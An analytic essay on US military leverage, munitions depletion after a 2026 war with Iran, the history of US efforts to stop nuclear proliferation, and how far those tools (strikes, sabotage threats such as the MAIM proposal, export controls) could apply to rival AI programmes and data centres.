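The US military uses more than a hundred bases in about 50 countries. Host governments can refuse to let it use them for a particular operation, as Turkey did in 2003 when it barred American troops from invading Iraq through its territory. The navy's 11 large aircraft carriers can launch strikes without a base nearby, although repairs and training keep many at home. Long-range bombers can take off in Missouri, refuel in the air and attack targets in the Middle East, as they did in June 2025. US Cyber Command has around 6,000 people in teams that defend American networks and break into foreign ones.

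The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for fiscal 2027. The committee describes this as the largest annual defence appropriation in American history, adjusted for inflation, though at 3.22 percent of GDP it is well below the Cold War average. The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* reports that the administration is requesting $1.5 trillion in total, including the $350 billion it hopes to pass through reconciliation.

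Even so, the committee writes that operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". American forces hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran in the 39 days before a truce in early April. The Pentagon has not published how many weapons it fired, but CSIS, a think tank, has estimated it. The table combines figures from Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* and two CSIS papers, *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* and *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

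| Weapon | Purpose | Number used | Share of prewar stock | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Striking distant targets on land | More than 1,000 | About a third | 2030 or 2031 |
| Patriot | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | 1,050 to 1,430 | About half | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | Up to 290 | About half | Mid to late 2029 |

Over the past decade the Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year. At that rate, it would need nearly 12 years to replace the ones it fired. Larger orders will help, but slowly. A new order of THAAD interceptors, for example, takes almost four and a half years to complete. In June the administration asked for $21 billion for munitions as part of an $87.6 billion supplemental request (Edwards (2026), in *White House Submits $87.6B Supplemental Funding Request to Congress*). It also wants $43.4 billion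 to start multiyear munitions contracts, but as one-time money. The Senate committee objects that manufacturers will expand their factories only if they can count on steady orders.

The war is only one cause of the shortage. CBS News reports that two months before the war began, General Randy George, then the army's chief of staff, warned that Patriot and THAAD stocks would stay low until 2030. Officials said his warning was based on transfers to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and limited factory capacity.

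*Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), the latest stocktake, finds some stocks in good shape and a few critically short. According to a summary by the Russian news agency Interfax, the United States could resume the war against Iran, but there are serious concerns about a war with China. The United States still has plenty of weapons with a range below 450 kilometres. Aircraft can use these over a country whose air defences they have already damaged, as in Iran, but getting that close to targets deep inside China would be far more dangerous.

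### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to this, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes from new Iraqi sources that the 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. *Operation Opera Redux*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, reports that Saddam Hussein approved a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site. The raid did deny Iraq one way to make a bomb, and nobody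 knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. Former Iraqi officials may also have had reasons to describe their earlier work as peaceful. But the programme's growth after 1981 makes it hard to argue that the raid ended the threat.

Israel had more lasting success in Syria. In September 2007, after George W. Bush had declined to bomb the reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Israeli aircraft destroyed it. Syria did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt it. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks a government has to weigh before such a strike. Israel reduced the risk of war by saying nothing publicly for more than ten years, so Syria's president could pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria had also depended on North Korean help for a single reactor, whereas Iraq had thousands of its own scientists.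 The civil war that began in 2011 then made rebuilding almost impossible, so the raid was only partly responsible for the lasting result.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers found it in 2010, and reporters later traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally admitted it. It disabled nearly 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 centrifuges running at the time. American officials privately estimated that it set Iran back 18 months to two years, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium, so many outside experts thought the delay was shorter. A cyberattack like this kills nobody and is easier to deny than an air raid, but it needs a way into the target's network. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent for sabotaging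 AI. However, Reuters reported in 2015 that an attempt to use a version of Stuxnet there had failed because the country's networks were so isolated.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that governments rarely attack nuclear programmes. He and fellow political scientist Sarah Kreps collected cases since the Second World War in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either if they had recently fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic and if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. States attack when they feel gravely threatened and think they can succeed, so the results of past raids are probably a poor guide to how an attack on a stronger country would turn out. The United States considered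 attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 American bombers joined an Israeli campaign against Iran and struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. An early intelligence assessment estimated that they had set it back by only a few months, and the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong" (MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025)).

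American agencies later settled on a somewhat longer delay of about six months. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, and afterwards within nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from May 2026. By May the United States and Israel had fought a second, much larger war, but the estimate had not changed. American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets, and few important nuclear targets remained that they could destroy easily and safely.

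The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, but they apparently left most of the enriched uranium intact. Inspectors cannot account for about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. About half is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. American officials have considered sending troops to seize the uranium, which would be far more dangerous than bombing.

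These estimates measure how fast Iran could build a bomb if it tried, and it may not be trying. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites since June 2025 (NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*). That period is longer than the six months the strikes are supposed to have added. Iran may fear another attack, or it may be working elsewhere. In 2025 it told inspectors about another enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let them see it. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that the plant's location and condition are unknown. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes growing alarm about another site at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

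Ephraim Asculai, a former official of Israel's atomic energy commission, doubts that the damage will delay Iran by more than another two or three years, because Iran still has its staff, its knowledge and most of the equipment it needs (Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*). David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists may have done more damage than the official estimates suggest, since practical skill is harder to replace than written knowledge. The best assessments range from about six months to three years. Fear of further strikes may account for much of the longer delay, and the United States can sustain that fear only while it has the missiles and the will to strike again.

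### How long an attack on a data centre might last

An attacker can roughly estimate how long a strike would delay a rival by multiplying the chance that it knows where the rival's main training site is, the chance that an attack destroys the site, and the time needed to rebuild. With illustrative values of 60 percent, 80 percent and 18 months, the expected delay is 0.6 × 0.8 × 18, or about 9 months.

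This is the average of a 48 percent chance of an 18-month delay and a 52 percent chance of no delay. A government that prepares for an attack can reduce all three numbers, but the table changes only some of them.

| Target's preparation | Attacker knows the sites | Attack succeeds | Time to recover | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| Disperses chips among small sites | 30% | 80% | 18 months | 4.3 months |
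| Also stores spare chips | 30% | 80% | 9 months | 2.2 months |
| Also keeps its engineers and plans safe | 30% | 80% | 6 months | 1.4 months |

Dispersal helps mainly because small sites are harder to find. If the attacker still knew where 60 percent of them were, it would destroy the same share of the chips on average, though it would be less likely to stop the project completely. Spare chips matter more for AI than spare parts do for most industries, because an empty building is quick to equip but replacement chips may take years to obtain. Export controls make an attack more effective, because a Chinese company that lost 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips would struggle to replace them, while an American company could order more.

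The estimate also assumes that the target will not do what Iraq did and work harder after the attack. Suppose a government is five years from finishing and an attack delays it by 18 months, leaving six and a half years of work at its old pace. If the attack persuades it to spend enough to work 30 percent faster, it still finishes in five years. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, warns of this effect, especially in states with advanced nuclear skills, and adds that air strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

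A delay of a few months could still matter much more in AI than in a nuclear programme that takes a decade. The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones. If two companies are racing to the same capability, a nine-month delay might decide which gets there first, though the rival could catch up soon after through distillation or theft.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

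On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in the first real test of attacks on large commercial data centres. Two sites took direct hits and a nearby explosion damaged the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Several large Emirati banks reported disruption.

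Amazon divides each cloud region into zones with separate buildings and power, so customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The design did not protect customers against an enemy that attacked several sites at once.

More than six months later, the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), Hindustan Times' copy of a Wall Street Journal story. But Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, so many could presumably resume work long before it finished repairs. An AI developer could do the same if it had spare capacity abroad, but not if it had put most of its chips into a single site.

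Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military computing there. Amazon declined to comment. An air force contractor told reporters that the military keeps its more sensitive data at facilities in the United States, though the attack might have affected contractors' data. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for a reported American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power project. Bahrain had not confirmed the claim when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) appeared.

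The attacks made it riskier to put American computing in the Gulf, though they did not make the United States stop fighting. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which had agreed to be the first tenant of the huge new campus in Abu Dhabi, had still not signed a lease by September. The reason is unclear. When Washington lets a Gulf state buy advanced chips in return for loosening its ties to China, it also places those chips within range of Iranian drones.

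### Interdiction at sea

The navy can also stop equipment before it reaches a programme. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States had to let the ship go because there was no legal ground to seize the cargo. The following year the Bush administration launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments pledge to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, though China has not.

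The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget, and it created no new right to board ships on the high seas. A navy generally needs permission from the country where the ship is registered. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Some of these agreements treat a failure to reply within a few hours as consent.

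Its best-known success came in October 2003, when German and Italian officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, but it had been negotiating since March, so the seizure may only have hastened a decision that was already likely.

AI chips fall outside the initiative. Warships are also badly placed to stop them, because chips are light for their value and often travel by air. An H100 server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so one large cargo plane could carry roughly 8,000 chips. Customs officers in Singapore or Malaysia could stop such a shipment more easily than an American destroyer, if their governments wanted them to.

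The United States has gone much further against Iran by blockading its ports. By early December it had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump says the blockade is working so well that he no longer needs an agreement. But Iran has kept the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping and says its conditions for reopening it are not negotiable. The blockade has hurt Iran's economy but has not yet changed its conduct, so it has not yet succeeded as leverage.

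### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A threat can sometimes achieve what an attack would, with much less harm and expense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

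One argument for deterrence is that a government would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it might gain enough military power to dominate everyone else. Since either outcome threatens the government's survival, it would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a rival that expected this would see little point in trying.

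Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Their term for this form of deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction", recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Sabotage demands much better information and quicker decisions than nuclear retaliation, because it has to come before a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict, rather than after an unmistakable attack.

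The proposal's most convincing claim is that large projects are vulnerable. The biggest data centres stand above ground and depend on outside power, and thousands of people build and run them. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and might bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and saboteurs could still get in. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a saboteur could do damage without leaving clear proof. The proposal would need no treaty, and a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections that showed its projects were harmless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) shares part of this optimism, predicting that mutual deterrence will slow both sides down.

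Critics doubt that governments could agree on what would justify an attack. Developers improve models and automate research gradually, so there is no single event as clear as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should state their thresholds and distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They regard a fast, largely automated cycle of AI improving AI as the main path to dominance, which suggests where a threshold might go. But they list defining thresholds among the hard problems that remain, so diplomats would still have to work them out.

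Poor visibility is an equally serious problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that the system would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy today. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing its secrets. Satellites can find the largest sites, but a government that couldn't detect a dispersed project or a better algorithm would either miss the danger or attack on suspicion alone.

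The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they present the threat of sabotage as something that already exists, not as a call for attacks. They want governments to develop better cyber options, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. These steps would reduce the danger but require considerable trust, and a government that thought its rival was months from permanent dominance would have every reason to hide and protect its own project.

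The system would probably restrain the United States more than China, because American companies have most of the world's AI compute and so offer many more targets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the vulnerability as shared and oppose an American project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, partly because China would try to stop it. An administration that wants to keep a commanding lead would have to decide whether it is worth the risk of sabotage.

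### Weak states, China and Taiwan

The United States can destroy most known sites in a country such as Iran and strike again if the government rebuilds them. With AI, it can usually keep a weak state from building a cluster by refusing an export licence, without starting a war or prompting the closure of a strait. Such a state can't make advanced chips and has to buy them from American companies or their foreign customers. Force might help in the narrower case of a government that had already smuggled in a large cluster and refused to give it up.

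China can retaliate against any American attack. It has several hundred nuclear warheads, enough missiles to hit American bases across East Asia, and the ability to attack American data centres through computer networks. An air strike on a Chinese data centre would risk a catastrophe for a delay that might last months. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it would invite similar attacks on American companies, which have more compute to lose. American force is therefore a poor way to stop Chinese AI development, though it may deter China from using force itself.

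Taiwan matters most here because of TSMC's factories. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons and keeps forces nearby that could help. If these deter an invasion or blockade, they protect the chip supply that American export controls and AI companies depend on. If deterrence fails, military victory might not save the factories, because they need constant imports, power and skilled staff, and fighting could cut off all three.

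The war with Iran has weakened this protection. Mark Cancian of CSIS told CBS News that Patriot and THAAD would be the army munitions most heavily used in a war with China, and both are among the weapons in shortest supply. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* judged that even before the fighting began, stocks were too small for a war with a comparable power. American submarines, bombers and the risk of nuclear war may still deter Chinese leaders. But every interceptor fired over the Gulf leaves commanders with one fewer to send to Taiwan until factories replace it, which will probably take until 2029 for THAAD.

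## How the United States kept other states from building nuclear weapons

The United States has been more successful at stopping nuclear weapons programmes in countries it protects than in enemy countries. Allies that defy Washington risk losing American troops, arms and reactor fuel, which enemies usually do not receive.

### Inhibition as a strategy

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that American strategy after 1945 aimed to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds this to the two aims that most histories concentrate on, containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets and politics. American leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear attack and to keep their freedom of action, since even a small country can deter a large one if it has the bomb. Gavin argues that this aim explains policies that containment cannot. For example, a nuclear-armed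 West Germany would have helped to contain the Soviet Union, yet the United States worked to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

The United States used a wide range of tools. A security guarantee, a promise to defend a country, reduced that country's need for a bomb, and the threat of losing the guarantee discouraged it from building one. Sanctions cut off aid, loans or trade. Because a bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, export rules restricted the sale of enrichment plants and of reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States sold allies enriched uranium for their power stations, so they had less need for their own enrichment plants, and it could stop deliveries if they broke the rules. It also used treaties and, very occasionally, military attacks.

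Gavin describes an effort that lasted seven decades, but its intensity varied greatly. In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate a rival account, Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018). Miller finds that Washington judged each country separately until China tested a bomb in 1964. President Eisenhower thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, and American officials considered helping France. China's test, and then India's in 1974, convinced officials that each new nuclear state would lead its neighbours to follow. Even after China's test, President Nixon showed little interest in the problem until 1974. The aim seems to have lasted as long as Gavin says, but other aims came first for long periods.

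### West Germany

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, which left it free to seek them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister negotiated a joint nuclear project with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended it after he came to power in Paris. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg, even though the United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany, along with nuclear weapons to which German forces had physical access.

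In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) uses the case to argue that, contrary to the common view, a security guarantee is not enough to stop an ally from wanting a bomb. An ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one, and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

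The United States used both threats and inducements to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, the Kennedy administration warned that American troops might go home if West Germany followed France's independent course. It also offered West Germany a share in the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. President Johnson later dropped the fleet, partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to a nonproliferation treaty while the United States was still offering it, and West German leaders again showed interest in a bomb. NATO then gave them a regular say in nuclear planning. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it renounced nuclear weapons, in November 1969.

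Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, accepts that American threats and promises forced West Germany to back down, but points out that Gerzhoy doesn't establish how many troops or how much consultation it takes to reassure an ally. The timing also suggests another cause, since Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, had become chancellor only a month before West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is harder to dismiss Gerzhoy's wider count, in which 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway.

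### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, had watched the United States withdraw a division from his country in 1971 and then abandon South Vietnam. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a CIA report saying that he authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017) describes another secret report, which said he had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. American analysts thought 1980 was more realistic (The Diplomat, *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear*, 2023).

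Park had to buy the means of making plutonium from other countries, so his officials negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for a reactor. They expected Washington to accept the French plant as a fait accompli because Japan was building something similar (APLN, *The Long Saga of Nuclear ‘Vortex Politics’ in Korea*). In June 1975 Park told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the American nuclear umbrella "were to be removed" (*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*).

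Ambassador Richard Sneider led the American effort to make Park give up the French contract, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017). He made a formal demand in September 1975 (The Korea Times, 2008). American officials threatened to hold back loans and export licences for South Korea's next power reactor, and eventually warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. They also offered help with civilian nuclear power if Park complied. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* stresses that Washington also needed cooperation from the two suppliers, Canada and France. Canada delayed its reactor sale, and France let South Korea out of the contract.

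Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. The United States had made a credible threat to leave South Korea, but its promise to stay looked weaker after President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops. He shelved the plan two years later. South Korean scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982, and international inspectors learned of it only in 2004.

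### Taiwan

Taiwan's defence ministry drew up a plan to make plutonium for weapons in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. President Chiang Kai-shek rejected it on the advice of a physicist, Ta-you Wu, whom some in the military later called a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But government scientists kept working towards the ability to make nuclear weapons, and bought a Canadian research reactor of the same model that later produced the plutonium for India's test.

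Declassified cables in Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) show that the United States argued with Taiwan for years over its nuclear program. A Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked the relations Washington was trying to build with Beijing. In 1972 American intelligence estimated that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that Taiwan was unlikely to have a usable weapon before 1978.

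| Year | What American officials learned | What they demanded | What Taiwan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies | No plant, or nuclear cooperation would be at risk | Said it had dropped the idea |
| 1976 | A state laboratory was secretly seeking reprocessing technology | No reprocessing in Taiwan | Promised this in writing |
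| 1977 | The laboratory had approached a Dutch company, and the reactor's fuel pond had an unmonitored exit | Suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end work on bomb materials | Stopped the reactor and closed the suspect laboratory |
| 1978 | A military institute might be enriching uranium | Firmer assurances | Promised not to develop any nuclear device |
| 1988 | Taiwan had built a facility for separating plutonium | Dismantle it and shut the reactor | Complied |

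Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained in 1978 that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He put up with it because Taiwan relied on the United States for arms, reactor fuel and defence. American experts visited repeatedly, and Chiang offered to pay for some to live there. But the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising Beijing in 1979, and Taiwanese officials then had a new reason to want a bomb. One told a defence symposium that Taiwan need not keep its promise "strictly and suffer".

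The case ended only because the CIA had an agent inside, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the laboratory's deputy director. In January 1988 the CIA brought him and his family to the United States, according to ABC17 News, and the Reagan administration used his evidence to press Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui. By March Taiwan had stopped work on the secret plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The United States had far more leverage over Taiwan than over most countries, but it still needed 15 years and a spy to make Taiwan keep its promises.

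### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes. By Miller's count, sanctions stopped only 3 of the 22 programmes against which the United States imposed them, but he argues that this figure misses the governments that never started one because they feared sanctions. He tests the argument with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a separate list of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

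Suppose 15 governments want a bomb, and 10 of them depend on American trade and protection. The threat of sanctions deters nine of those ten. The tenth misjudges the threat and starts a programme, then gives it up when sanctions are imposed. The other five have little to lose and carry on despite sanctions. An observer who looks only at the sanctions imposed would see one success in six, though the policy kept ten of the 15 governments from building a bomb. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the threat determines which countries are in the observer's sample.

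The threat of sanctions also has to be believable, and Miller thinks it became so only in the late 1970s. The Symington Amendment of 1976 required the president to cut off most aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without full international inspection. A 1977 law did the same for reprocessing, and a 1978 law made inspection a condition of American nuclear exports. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before these laws, so they had less reason to expect punishment. In the thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller finds that sanctions can stop a programme already under way in such cases, where a government dependent on the United States has underestimated the risk.

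Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since (Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*). This decline after the laws passed fits his argument. In his reply to the reviewers gathered by Saunders and colleagues, Miller adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a programme since the late 1970s.

Other changes in the same decade could explain part of this. Fuhrmann, who also studied attacks on nuclear sites, suggests the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, may account for some of the effect. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough. Julia Macdonald points out that nuclear suppliers tightened their rules at about the same time as Congress did. She also notes that Miller mostly infers foreign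 leaders' fears from their actions. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the American threats but hoped to keep its work secret. Miller concedes that he had few records of leaders' private discussions.

His evidence that dependence matters is stronger than his evidence that the laws made the difference. The laws, the treaty and the supplier rules all came within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The supplier rules applied to every buyer, though, so they can't easily explain why American allies in particular stopped launching new programmes.

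How much inducements contributed is also unclear. Andrew Coe argues that they should work whenever they are generous and believable, just as sanctions do, and that France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to get the benefits anyway. Miller agrees that inducements can help, and recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a government strikes a deal, since it gains little by complying if the penalties continue (Miller 2019).

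### Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and early 1960s, before nuclear suppliers had common export rules. In 1963 Kennedy warned that American support would suffer unless Israel let Americans inspect the site. Israel allowed visits but controlled what the visitors saw. It bought most of its weapons from France until 1967, so it depended much less on the United States than it does now. By the time that changed, Israel probably had a bomb. In 1969 Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently agreed that Washington would stop pressing Israel over the bomb as long as Israel neither tested nor announced it. Washington could tolerate a secret bomb more easily because it put less pressure on Israel's neighbours to build their own.

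India had no American security guarantee that Washington could threaten to withdraw. It had fought China in 1962 and belonged to neither Cold War bloc. According to the historian Jayita Sarkar, the Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. After the test, Washington had some leverage through its sales of reactor fuel to India, but President Carter waived new rules that would have stopped the sales.

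Pakistan is the hardest case for Miller, because it relied on American aid. It began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not stop the work. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant under American pressure, but the engineer A. Q. Khan had already brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance, so it resumed large-scale aid. It cut off that aid only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. By then Pakistan could assemble a bomb. Sarkar concludes that a policy with exceptions like this was never really universal. Miller replies that the United States still opposed the spread of the bomb far more consistently than it had before 1964, and suggests that a stronger alliance might have persuaded Pakistan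 to stop.

North Korea traded almost nothing with the United States and relied on China for fuel and food. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement in return for oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have made the country poorer but have not made it disarm. China could have applied more pressure, but it feared that North Korea would collapse.

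American leverage was weak over India and North Korea, came too late for Israel, and gave way to a more urgent aim in Pakistan.

### Rivals who agreed to deny others

India's test showed that a country could make a bomb with equipment sold for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven suppliers, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting secretly in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer of listed equipment had to promise not to use it for explosives, accept international inspection and get the seller's consent before passing on sensitive items. France and West Germany resisted a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, so the guidelines asked only for "restraint" in selling them.

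The Soviet Union was then the main target of CoCom's export controls, but it had its own reasons to join this group. It particularly feared a West German bomb, and it had helped China's nuclear programme before the two countries became enemies. Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Coe summarises in the roundtable, describe the superpowers' cooperation as collusion. If Washington let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would let its friends have it too. Neither side would gain much, and both would lose influence over countries that no longer needed their protection.

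The rules took years to have much effect. West Germany refused to cancel a 1975 deal to sell Brazil reactors, enrichment technology and a reprocessing plant. Macdonald cites research suggesting that the group had little influence until the 1990s, when it added controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Miller is more positive. Before 1980 European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Israel, Pakistan and Iraq, and he knows of no clear case since in which a European government approved such a sale. He credits American pressure as well as the group, and doubts that export rules work unless someone punishes violations.

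### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips resemble plutonium in that very few places make them and a programme cannot go far without them. South Korea's nuclear programme under Park Chung-hee stalled when it could not get plutonium. But a bomb always needs several kilograms of plutonium, whereas better software keeps reducing the number of chips a model needs. Chip controls can still hurt an AI programme that is well under way, though, because developers have to go on buying chips, while a country that has made its plutonium can keep its bombs for decades.

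Chips have much greater commercial value than reprocessing plants. South Korea could give up its reprocessing plant and still get electricity from its reactors, so Washington could block its route to a bomb without taking away the civilian benefit. Civilian and military AI can't be separated as cleanly, because the same chips can train a model for a bank or an army. The nearest equivalent to American reactor fuel is probably computing power rented from data centres under American control, which Washington can cut off. Taiwan accepted that kind of dependence for its reactors, but a government that sees AI as essential to its whole economy may be less willing to.

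Governments ran the nuclear weapons programs, while private companies do most AI work. Chiang Ching-kuo could close a state laboratory with a single order, and American inspectors knew which laboratory to visit. AI work is spread across many companies, and some publish their models for anyone to copy. A government that closes such a company cannot recall the copies. But companies that want American customers and chips may respond to penalties that a determined government would ignore. The exporters are also private, and they lobby to keep selling, as West German reactor companies did over sales to Brazil.

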